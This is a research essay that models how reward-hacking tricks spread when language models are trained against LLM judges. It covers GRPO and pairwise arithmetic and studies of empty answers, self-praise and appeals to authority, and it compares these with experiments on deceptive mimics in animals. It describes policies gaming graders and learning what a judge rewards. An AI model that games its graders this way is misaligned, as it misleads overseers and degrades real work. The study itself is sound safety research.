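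The factor also gives a trick that is already common an advantage over a better but rarer one. Suppose that 80% of outputs use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, 19% are plain answers that it accepts 20% of the time, and 1% use a new trick that it accepts 90% of the time. The average acceptance rate is about 53%, so the replicator equation predicts that the new trick will spread. Under the policy-gradient formula, the new trick's score rises, but the common trick's score rises about 16 times as fast, so the new trick's share falls. It can recover once the plain answers are nearly gone, if the policy still writes it. With three or more kinds of output, one that beats the average acceptance rate can therefore lose share even though its score is guaranteed to rise.

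A real language model does not keep a separate score for each trick, and updates to one output affect similar outputs, so the waiting times above are rough guides at best. The basic relationship has nevertheless held up in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics and models the change in a behaviour during reinforcement learning as its prevalence times its average advantage, the same product that Hennes and colleagues derive. In a companion equation, reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group. With one learning constant fitted on a single run, this equation's predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. However, those gains came from many components of the reward, not specifically from tricks.

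The formula is symmetrical in *p* and 1 − *p*, so once a trick has taken over, a policy unlearns it as slowly as it learned it. Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a policy-gradient learner hardly ever plays tails, and it adapts slowly. When the researchers added a third move that always forfeits the round, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. Even if a developer repaired the judge after a trick had taken over, the policy could keep using it for a long time.

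### A group of eight under GRPO

GRPO adds another step by dividing each grade's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the grades. Suppose that a yes-or-no judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers. The average grade is *q*, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). An accepted answer then gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

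+√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)),

and a rejected answer gets

−√(7*q*/(8(1 − *q*))).

Lyu and colleagues use the first of these formulas. I calculated the figures below by applying the formulas to a spreading trick, on the assumption that the judge accepts every answer with the trick and rejects every answer without it, so *q* is also the trick's share of the group. The figures were not measured in a training run.

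| Share of the group accepted (*q*) | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 1/2 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7/8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 1 | 0 | none left |

The reward for using the trick shrinks as it spreads, from 2.47 when only one answer uses it to zero when all do, while the penalty for a rejected answer grows sevenfold. The last answer without the trick gets −2.47 and would have got zero by using it, so it would gain exactly as much by switching as the first user did. The gain from switching is smallest when about half the answers use the trick. If three of the other seven use it, an answer that adopts it gains 1.66.

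An answer that solves the problem without the trick fares better, because a working judge accepts it too. If the other seven answers in the group use the trick, its advantage is zero, like theirs, so training neither penalizes the correct solution nor favors it over an empty phrase. If the policy solves only one problem in five, its attempts without the trick average about −2 in such groups. The formula also gives an accepted trick the largest advantage where few other answers pass, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation arose only on hard prompts.

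At *q* = 1, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the policy away from the trick. Yang and colleagues describe this score saturation. The policy can still produce an honest attempt, because softmax gives every output some probability. But if it does so only once in 10,000 outputs, a training step with 256 answers has about a 2.5% chance of including one.

If the judge accepts the trick only 90% of the time, there is still a training signal after every answer uses it, because about 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one rejection. Random rejections add only noise, but if the judge prefers some wordings of the trick to others, the policy will learn those wordings. The trick can therefore escalate without any change in the judge, once it is common enough for training to compare its variants with one another.

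When the trick accompanies real work, the signal for true quality can also return at takeover, because a fixed bonus for self-praise cancels out once every answer has it. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the judge otherwise scores quality accurately, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between answers. When half the answers in a large group praise themselves, being 0.1 better in quality raises an answer's advantage by only about 0.37. At takeover, the same difference raises it by 1. Training on quality then resumes, but every answer now includes self-praise. A grading scale with a ceiling could prevent this recovery, because the bonus might push both good and mediocre answers to the top mark.

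### Pairwise judging

With a pairwise judge, the payoff of a trick depends directly on what the opponent does. Suppose that all outputs are equally good, that an output with the trick beats a plain one with probability *w*, and that two outputs of the same kind each win half the time. Opponents come at random from a large population in which a share *p* uses the trick. A user's win rate is

*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*w*,

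and an abstainer's is

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)/2.

The difference is *w* − 1/2, whatever *p* is. These are again calculations, here with *w* = 0.9:

| Share using the trick | User's win rate | Abstainer's win rate | User's lead over the average | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Almost 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

As the trick spreads, the win rate of policies that use it falls from 90% to 50%, but the win rate of policies that don't use it falls just as far, from 50% to 10%. The users' decline alone therefore doesn't show that the trick has stopped working. A policy that dropped the trick at the end would lose 40 percentage points, as much as the first policy gained by adopting it.

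The average win rate is one half in every row, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. A developer who trains a policy by comparing its own answers would therefore see no change in the average score as the trick takes over. If the judge instead grades each answer separately, the average score rises as the trick spreads, so the developer has a change to investigate.

The constant incentive depends on the judge choosing at random between two answers that both use the trick. In practice, the judge may choose the better answer, so that policies using the trick compete on quality again. It may also choose the answer that uses the trick more heavily. If an answer with three sentences of self-praise usually beats an answer with one, the one-sentence version becomes the new baseline, and the same calculation then applies to the three-sentence version.

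### When using the trick costs something

So far, a policy loses nothing by using the trick. Now let each user pay a cost *c*, measured in the same units as the win rate. The cost must come from something other than the judge's verdict, such as a separate penalty for length or, for a deployed competitor, the risk of getting caught. Two competitors who can each use the trick or abstain face these payoffs:

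| | Opponent abstains | Opponent uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 1/2 | 1 − *w* |
| Use the trick | *w* − *c* | 1/2 − *c* |

When *c* is less than *w* − 1/2, each side does better by using the trick, whether or not its opponent does. If *c* is also above zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides do worse when both use the trick than when both abstain. With *w* = 0.9, this holds for any *c* between 0 and 0.4. At *c* = 0.1, two users get 0.4 each, but they would get 0.5 each if both abstained.

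If using the trick subtracts nothing from a competitor's payoff, the competitors are no worse off when they all use it, and only those who rely on the judge's verdicts may lose. If it subtracts more than 0.4, the trick is not worth using even against a competitor that doesn't use it. The dilemma describes separate competitors better than the samples of one policy, because samples don't choose anything and the developer can penalize all of them at once.

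The result changes when only one entry can win. Suppose a judge picks one winner from eight equally good entries and chooses at random among those with the trick, if there are any. The first entry to use the trick raises its chance of winning from 1/8 to 1. If seven already use it, the eighth raises its chance only from 0 to 1/8 by joining them. The incentive therefore falls from 0.875 to 0.125, although the judge has not changed. If using the trick carried a penalty of 0.2, a fourth user would gain 0.05 and a fifth would only break even, so the trick would stop spreading at about half of the entries.

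This is negative frequency dependence with a fixed judge, and it arises because entries using the trick compete for the same prize. It limits the trick's spread only because using the trick also carries a disadvantage. Without that disadvantage, all eight entries would adopt it. Neither calculation can show how a real judge treats a field in which many entries use the trick, which competition experiments examine.

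### The RLHF game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences between answers, often using a classifier trained to stand in for those people. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) uses the replicator equation to analyse RLHF as a game between two populations of model instances. Each instance gives either aligned or misaligned answers, where aligned answers follow the intentions behind the prompt and human values. When the judge compares one of each, it rewards the aligned answer, with an error rate of *ε*. When both answers are of the same kind, the two populations split a total payoff of 1, about evenly if the judge is neutral.

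With a neutral judge and a small *ε*, aligned answers do better whatever the other population does, and both populations become aligned. If *ε* exceeds one half, the judge prefers misaligned answers more often than not, and the same equations lead both populations to misalignment. Setting *ε* to 0.9 reproduces the pairwise example above, with the trick in place of misalignment. Mattsson's encouraging result for neutral judges therefore holds only if no trick beats good answers more than half the time.

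Mattsson also considers a judge that is biased against one population whatever it writes. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and the disfavoured population wins only 5% of comparisons when both answers are aligned. The judge's errors would let it win 10% with misaligned answers, so training makes it misaligned while its rival stays aligned. Mattsson presents this split as the stable outcome when the bias applies both to pairs of aligned answers and to pairs of misaligned ones.

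The payoffs in the paper do not support that conclusion. If the disfavoured population also wins only 5% when both answers are misaligned, its rival can raise its own win rate from 90% to 95% by becoming misaligned too. The disfavoured population then does better by returning to aligned answers, its rival follows, and the cycle starts again. The split is stable if the bias affects only pairs of aligned answers. In either case, a bias against a particular model differs from a trick that any policy can learn, because no policy can learn to be the favoured model.

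### Why varied training favours general tricks

The calculations so far assume that a trick works equally well on every prompt. Training usually mixes many kinds of task, and some tricks work on only a few of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

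Training on more kinds of task can favor a general strategy over a narrow trick. Suppose a narrow trick works on one kind of task, where it makes up 1% of the policy's outputs. A general strategy works on every task but makes up only 0.1% of outputs, and the judge accepts both equally often. If training consists of 100,000 outputs on that one task, the policy tries the narrow trick 1,000 times and the general strategy 100 times. If the same number of outputs is spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the policy tries the narrow trick only 10 times on the task where it works, but still tries the general strategy 100 times. The two counts are equal at ten kinds of task because the narrow trick starts out ten times as common.

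*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy mathematical model, similarly finds that reward-seeking reasoning can dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, which also follows from the count above. Both results depend on learning carrying over between tasks. If practising a general strategy in mathematics did not make it more likely to be used in medical advice, diverse training would give that strategy no advantage.

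A policy that trains on many tasks against one LLM judge should be more likely to settle on a trick that works across most of them. An empty phrase that passes as the solution to a mathematics problem may be useless in an essay, but the policy can add an assurance that the answer meets all the criteria to almost any response. A still more general strategy would be to work out what the judge rewards and supply it, which would let the policy find new tricks for new tasks.

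Evidence that training produces this last strategy is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI took a model at different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach it that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things. The model increasingly followed the grader as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment varied the diversity of training while holding its length constant, so they leave the prediction about variety largely untested.

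## Experiments with animals and people as the deceived party

Unlike a fixed judge, animals and people can change how they respond to a deceptive signal. When a signal becomes unreliable, they may ignore it, examine the sender more closely, rely on who the sender is, or keep responding to it because ignoring a true signal would be too harmful. Showing negative frequency dependence requires comparing how well deceivers do when they are rare and when they are common, so evidence that receivers become more cautious isn't enough.

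### Changing the ratio of mimics to defended animals

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that controlled the ratio of harmless mimics to unpalatable prey. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic cage experiment by Brower in which birds ate more of the mimics as the percentage of unpalatable prey fell. Toads and frogs behaved similarly in an experiment with honeybees.

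Finkbeiner and colleagues looked for the same effect in the wild, using paper butterflies with plasticine bodies that would show beak marks. They copied two species with nearly identical wings, a presumably distasteful model and a presumably harmless mimic. They put out 500 of each in Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, and 500 of each in Ecuador, where the mimic is much rarer. Over four days, birds attacked 11.2% of the mimics and 6.0% of the models in Costa Rica, and 1.8% of the mimics and 2.0% of the models in Ecuador.

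Birds in Ecuador attacked every kind of paper butterfly less than birds in Costa Rica did, so the mimic is best compared with another harmless species used as a control in each country. In Costa Rica, the mimic suffered slightly more attacks than the control (56 against 52), so its resemblance gave it no visible protection. In Ecuador, it suffered about half as many attacks as the control (9 against 17). The model species suffered just under 60% as many attacks as the control in both countries. Common mimics had apparently lost their own protection without weakening that of the species they copied.

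The two species differ slightly in the white of their wings, so the result fits the prediction that predators tolerate less difference where mimics are common. But the experiment used only one location per ratio, and the locations could differ in other ways, such as which birds live there. Nine attacks are also too few for a precise estimate.

Protection can also fail when the model species becomes rarer. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig report in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model* that predators avoided replicas of harmless snakes with coral snake colours only where the venomous coral snakes lived. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), the team placed about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, 22 with coral snakes and 18 without. Some replicas had coloured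 rings, while striped and plain brown ones served as controls. Several weeks later, the researchers checked the replicas for tooth marks from foxes, raccoons and other mammals. Attacks on the ringed replicas rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes became scarce.

This is good evidence that mimicry depends on the abundance of the model species, though the researchers did not vary the number of mimics. Likewise, a feature could stop indicating a good answer if the good answers that had it disappeared, even if no more policies adopted the trick. The response to such a change may be slow. A coral snake's bite can kill, so the researchers think predators evolved to avoid the pattern rather than learning to from experience. The results do not fully explain why harmless ringed snakes still live in some places without coral snakes.

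A field study appears to show negative frequency dependence more directly, but its evidence is weaker. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of harmless sea snakes in New Caledonia, with 2,673 captures of 1,427 snakes. About 80% were black, and the rest had bands like those of venomous species nearby. A colour's share tended to fall after a year in which it was unusually common and to rise after a year in which it was rare.

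Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If a colour's share fluctuated around a fixed level, it would usually fall after an unusually high year, just as the roll after a six is usually lower. Black snakes, which the researchers don't regard as mimics, also showed the pattern. Nobody observed what predators chose, and survival among the marked snakes did not differ by colour. Shine and colleagues suggest that predators act mainly on newborns, which would explain the similar survival rates, but they can't test this with their data.

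### Ignoring the signal

A receiver may stop heeding a warning after enough harmless experiences. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* (2026), Wagner, Kraker and colleagues let 25 Italian wall lizards walk past eight bowls, each holding three ants. The first two and last two bowls held harmless ants, mostly mimics, and the middle four held a chemically defended species. In a control run, all eight bowls held mimics. The lizards ate 1.9 times as many harmless ants when they had no experience of the defended species as they did after encountering it.

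The mimics also put the defended ants at greater risk. The lizards ate 1.4 times as many defended ants where the ants were close to the mimics. Some lizards that had already learned to avoid the defended ants started eating them again after eating mimics from neighbouring bowls. In the control run, the difference between the same two bowl positions was smaller and not statistically significant.

This mechanism should make mimicry less effective as mimics become common, but the experiment did not vary the proportion of mimics. The main runs offered equal numbers of mimics and defended ants to lizards that had not eaten for ten days. On the trails the two species share in nature, there are only 2.4 mimics for every 100 defended ants, so a lizard has far fewer chances to unlearn its aversion.

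The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, deceives animals that lose interest in its alarm calls within an hour. A drongo follows other animals as they feed and warns them of real predators. When one of these animals finds a large item of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and steal the food while the animal hides. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos. Stolen food makes up 23% of the birds' diet by weight.

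The researchers played alarm calls to 22 pied babblers, which drongos often rob, and timed how long each bird took to resume feeding. Each test used three calls, 20 minutes apart. The babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third call if all three were the same, but not if the third was a different type of alarm. Drongos take advantage of this, changing their call in 74% of 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target. They were more likely to switch after a failed attempt, and doing so made the next theft more likely to succeed.

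The playbacks are direct evidence that a deceptive call loses its effect with repetition. They don't show what happens as a larger share of alarms becomes false, because the researchers varied only the sequence of calls and no predator was present for any of them. The babblers also discounted only the call they had heard repeatedly. A drongo knows 17 alarm calls on average, so when the payoff from one falls, it can switch to another. A policy that knew several tricks could do the same against a developer who patched the judge for one trick at a time. Flower and colleagues caution that victims might eventually lose interest in the whole repertoire, or learn to distrust an individual drongo whatever call it uses.

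Some receivers ignore a signal only when the sender could gain by deceiving them. Tufted capuchin monkeys make a hiccuping alarm call when they see a wild cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also make it near food that a dominant monkey controls, and sometimes get the food when others flee. In an earlier study by Wheeler, monkeys competing for food ignored 70.5% of these calls.

Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested whether the monkeys could tell by sound which calls were false. Away from contested food, they played 12 alarms prompted by predators or realistic substitutes and 12 false alarms, each to a different monkey. The monkeys reacted to 10 of the predator alarms and 11 of the false ones. Acoustic analysis also showed little or no difference between the calls. Monkeys therefore seem to ignore alarms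 near food because of the setting rather than the sound.

Near contested food, the monkeys fled less often in response to calls but looked around about as often as elsewhere. Looking takes little energy and gives a deceiver no chance to reach the food. Fleeing less may be a defence against deception, but Wheeler and Hammerschmidt leave open the possibility that monkeys competing for food might ignore all calls. The study did not vary the proportion of false alarms, so at most it shows selective caution.

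### Sampling further

When appearance is a poor guide, a predator can taste its prey before deciding whether to eat it. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, tested wild birds at six sites in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. They put out 4,800 mealworms on coloured squares. Mealworms on one colour were always edible. On the other colour, some contained bitter quinine and the rest, the mimics, contained only water. The mimics' share was different at each site in a city, ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

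The researchers counted a mealworm as tasted and rejected if a bird had clearly attacked it but left part of it behind. In both cities, this happened most often when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the ambiguous prey. That makes sense if birds taste when they are uncertain. A bird can avoid such prey without tasting it when nearly all of it is bitter, and can eat it without checking when nearly all of it is edible. Scrutiny may therefore fall again as deception becomes very common, because the receiver already knows that the signal is usually false.

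The results are less clear among only the prey that birds attacked. In Kyoto, the proportion they rejected still peaked at intermediate shares of mimics. In Nanning, it was highest when there were no mimics and lowest when all the prey were mimics, as one would expect if birds spat out whatever tasted bad. Rejection of the edible control prey also varied between the Kyoto sites, so differences between the sites may explain some of the pattern there. The experiment varied the mimics' share but mainly measured the birds' caution, not how many mimics survived, and a mealworm that a bird has bitten and rejected may die anyway.

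The lizards tested prey more gently. When an experienced lizard hesitated over an ant, it sometimes touched the ant with its tongue, then attacked if the ant was a mimic and moved on if the ant was defended. An accurate test that takes little effort can remove the payoff of deception even when the signal remains ambiguous. An LLM judge can do something similar only if its developer gives it a way to check the work, such as a program that tests the final answer.

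### Using the sender's identity

Siberian jays judge an alarm partly by who gives it. They live in family groups, and neighbours that intrude on a group's territory sometimes give false hawk alarms to get at the group's food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded alarms to breeding birds feeding alone in northern Sweden. In the first experiment, 12 birds each heard alarms from a former member of their group and from a stranger. On average, they left the food 0.3 seconds after the former member's call and 9.2 seconds after the stranger's. They stayed away for about seven minutes after the former member's call and about three after the stranger's.

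The second experiment compared neighbours with strangers. The jays took about 20 seconds to leave after a neighbour's call and 15 after a stranger's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jays meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity was not enough to earn trust. Having no history of deceiving the listener was not enough either, because the strangers lived at least 6 kilometres away and had probably never deceived it. The jays did heed birds they had once lived with, even after two to five years apart, and kinship made no detectable difference.

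The researchers observed a false alarm about every five days but saw jays encounter a perched hawk only about once in 8.5 months. There were roughly 50 false alarms for each hawk encounter, so jays have good reason to discount a neighbour's call. But the playbacks compared kinds of sender without varying how often any of them lied, so they show selective trust but not negative frequency dependence.

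This selectivity makes a deceiver's payoff depend on its relationship with the receiver as well as on the signal. A judge that sees only an answer's text cannot use this defence, but an employer or website that knows the source could. A drawback of the jays' rule is that they discount honest strangers along with dishonest neighbours.

### Continuing to fall for it

Even the jays sometimes respond to strangers' alarms. In an earlier playback experiment that Cunha and Griesser describe, breeders feeding with young birds fled immediately when they heard an unknown breeder's hawk alarm. The researchers suggest that young birds need to learn what the alarm means, so their elders respond whoever the caller is. Ignoring the call may do more harm when young birds are present, which would give deceivers a chance to exploit the response.

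Pike and Burman varied the penalty for a mistake directly, with people in the predator's place. Each of 30 participants judged 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels. The model species had roughly equal amounts of the two colours, while mimics ranged from 20% to 80% blue. Participants gained a point for attacking a mimic. If they attacked a member of the model species, they lost a point and received either a mild electric shock or a harmless buzz, depending on their randomly assigned group.

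Participants who risked a shock let cruder mimics escape. The mimics they spared were, on average, about 6 percentage points further from an even colour mix than those the other group spared. They also took longer to attack a pattern that closely resembled the model species. Overall, participants avoided the model species 93% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. The risk of a shock therefore made people more willing to miss a mimic without clearly improving their ability to recognize the model species.

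The researchers did not test different shares of mimics, so this is evidence about caution, and it supports the part of the attack threshold that concerns stakes. Babblers may face a similar trade-off. A babbler that ignored every drongo would lose less food to theft, but it would also miss warnings of real predators, which allow babblers to spend more time feeding.

### When senders and receivers evolve together

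Over many generations, senders may stop producing a signal as receivers stop responding to it. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues observed this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015). Its cells release a signal molecule that prompts them all to make enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. Any nearby cell can feed on the digested protein, including mutants that neither signal nor make the enzymes.

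The researchers grew bacteria in sets of ten separate cultures, then mixed each set and picked one, two or ten clones to start each culture in the next round. The fewer clones they used, the more closely related the cells in a culture were. After 20 rounds, or about 120 generations, signalling and enzyme production had fallen below their original levels in the ten-clone cultures and risen above them in the one-clone cultures. The ten-clone cultures also responded less to added signal.

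Cheats beat honest cells within a mixed culture, but a culture full of cheats grows poorly and contributes few cells to the next round. When each culture contains only one clone, cheats have no honest cells to exploit. GRPO has no equivalent competition between groups, so a group in which every answer uses a trick does not lose out to an honest group.

The bacteria are a looser parallel to tricks than the mimics are, because the successful cheats sent less signal instead of faking it. A cell could in principle gain by signalling more, so that its neighbours made extra enzymes while it made few itself. The researchers showed that this would be an advantage, since a rare mutant that made no enzymes did even better when they added artificial signal. Yet no such strategy evolved, and they suggest that the cell's biology prevented it. Responding to the signal also makes a cell produce more of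 it, so high signalling and low response are hard to combine.

The experiment varied relatedness but measured the mutant's advantage at only one starting frequency, 5%. So it shows that honest signalling can break down when interests conflict, but not how a cheat's payoff changes as cheats spread.

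## Training runs against a fixed judge: how one trick takes over

A fixed judge that grades answers one at a time has no memory of earlier answers, unlike a babbler, which pays less attention to an alarm call after hearing it twice. Training runs against such a judge therefore cannot show whether a trick becomes less convincing as it spreads, but they can show which trick a policy finds, how fast it spreads, whether another replaces it, and whether the judge accepts more or fewer answers as the policy changes its wording.

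### Which trick comes first

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict, before training, which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit. They used 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone punctuation mark, an opening phrase with no solution after it, and an appeal to authority. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied each trick's propensity (how often the starting policy writes it) by its false-positive rate (how often the judge accepts it, measured on 471 mathematics problems). They called the product the trick's exposure. Multiplying exposure by 256, the number of answers in a training step, gives the expected number of accepted uses per step.

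Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these tricks unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a judge that accepted every trick would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 tricks per step. The researchers therefore planted the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced so that each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so each trick was rare in one version and common in another, regardless of whether the judges accepted it.

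The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, and three of the runs had no planted tricks. A trick counted as exploited when the share of wrong, accepted answers that used it rose at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first trick exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in six of these runs, and the trick with the highest propensity was exploited first in two. In five, the first trick exploited ranked highest on neither measure.

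In six further runs, each with only two planted tricks, the starting policy used one trick more often, but the judge accepted the other more readily. In one run, the policy initially appealed to authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. It gave an unsupported explanation of why its answer was right in only 0.6% of answers, but the judge accepted that 90% of the time. The appeal to authority had the higher exposure, at 3.3 accepted uses per step compared with 1.35, and it spread first. The trick with the higher exposure also spread first in the other five runs.

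A trick's exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the time before exploitation began, and exploited tricks had between 234 and 804 accepted uses before they met the threshold. This fits the policy-gradient arithmetic, in which a trick that starts one-tenth as common takes about nine times as long to spread.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify mathematics, scored 98% on a balanced test of right and wrong answers, while the original model scored 93%. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard prompts and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Another small judge, xVerify, accepted each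 trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse (2026)* likewise concludes that a checker's initial error rate does not fully explain how training turns out. Its experiments deliberately added flaws to the program that checked answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that the damage tracked the flaw's advantage multiplied by how often the policy triggered it at the start. A flaw that rewarded one word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Policies did not exploit a flaw that earned a reward only half the time, as the growth condition predicts when honest answers succeed more than half the time.

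### Hard prompts

In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited a trick only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The researchers also compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in whether the prompts were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a trick on the hard prompts but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

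Early in training, the judges accepted about 15% of the planted tricks on both hard and easy prompts, so the raw payoff was the same. The payoff relative to other answers was much higher on hard prompts, because the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of all answers to those, compared with nearly two-thirds of all answers to easy ones. An acceptance rate of 63%, like that of the punctuation mark, is therefore far above average on hard prompts but about average on easy ones. Under GRPO, each accepted trick also received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts.

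The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi review suggest that difficulty does matter. When policies could overwrite the program that evaluated them, hacking succeeded most easily where legitimate reward was scarce.

### From discovery to takeover

The tricks in the experiments above replaced the answer altogether, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues studied features that a policy can add to a real answer. CHERRL, their artificial judge described earlier, adds a fixed bonus to an ordinary rubric grade. One copy of a language model gives the grade, and another looks for the chosen feature. Because the system records the two scores separately, the researchers could see when training began to raise the bonus without improving the grade.

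They trained a four-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, each rewarding one of four features in either instruction-following tasks or medical questions. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
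| Medical questions | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing phrases | Not reported | None |
| Medical questions | Three-part structure | Not reported | None |

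An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than poor ones early in training. Features with low ratios took longest to catch on. The researchers suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces both, which gives the feature a head start. A trick could begin as a real sign of quality and spread to bad answers later. But there were only six onsets to compare. A feature's starting frequency could also matter, since the researchers attribute the lack of hacking in the two settings without it to the features being rare there.

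Most tricks spread quickly once the policy found them. In the medical runs, the prevalence of the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part structure was an exception, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it managed the structure in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. A policy can therefore be slow to adopt a trick because it is bad at performing it, even when the judge reliably rewards the trick.

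The size of the bonus affected when a trick took off more than how fast it then spread. With a bonus of 1 instead of 0.3, favoured words in medical answers took off at step 70 instead of step 133. The three-part structure still needed about 140 steps to get from 20% to 30%. This is roughly what one would expect from GRPO, which divides out much of a reward's size, though the slow spread was probably also partly because the structure was hard to produce.

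Some of these policies also became worse at their tasks. The policy that learned to praise itself in instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on a related benchmark, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. Self-praise takes only a sentence, so the space it takes up doesn't explain the drop. On the medical benchmark, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 42.8 and 47.4.

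Chance can also decide whether a takeover happens. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which ten runs differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the policies settled on these outputs within about 170 steps. Takeovers can be nearly complete. In the case that led Zhao and colleagues to study the problem, one opening phrase came to make up 94% of outputs.

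### When a better trick displaces the winner

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which trick wins first but not which one lasts. In six runs by Lyu and colleagues, another trick took off after the original winner. Each time, the later trick had the higher false-positive rate, and the judge accepted it more often than the earlier one between the two takeoffs.

Two of these runs paired the lone punctuation mark with the empty opening phrase. The judge accepted the punctuation mark 69% of the time and the opening phrase 86% of the time, but the starting policy wrote the punctuation mark about four times as often. Use of the punctuation mark rose sharply at step 40 in both runs. Use of the opening phrase rose sharply at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and the phrase had replaced the punctuation mark by the end of both.

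At the start, the judge accepted little more than a fifth of all answers, so either trick beat the average. Once most answers were just the punctuation mark, the average rose towards 69%, which left the punctuation mark with almost no advantage. The opening phrase still had one because its raw payoff was higher. The policy moved to that phrase, so the payoff escalated even though the judge hadn't changed.

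After spreading, the punctuation mark disappeared because a better competing trick raised the average payoff. Someone who tracked only the punctuation mark might have concluded that the judge was rewarding it less. A trick's falling share can therefore look like a falling raw payoff even when the judge has not changed.

The trick that the judge accepts most often does not always win. In one run that paired the appeal to authority with the unsupported explanation, the judge accepted the explanation far more often, but the policy stopped writing it before it could spread. The appeal to authority remained dominant, which the policy-gradient formula allows.

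### Blocking one trick

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks throughout training. In two, they blocked the trick with the highest false-positive rate, and the same trick took over as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the trick that had originally taken over, and exploitation began with a different trick only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

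Exposure predicted the winning trick in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Exposure failed in the run mentioned earlier, where the expected successor, a fake system message, barely beat the average acceptance rate and never spread. Patching a judge one weakness at a time may therefore help little if the policy already writes another trick that the judge accepts. However, the rule was in place from the first step, so these runs cannot show how a policy responds to a patch added after a trick has taken over.

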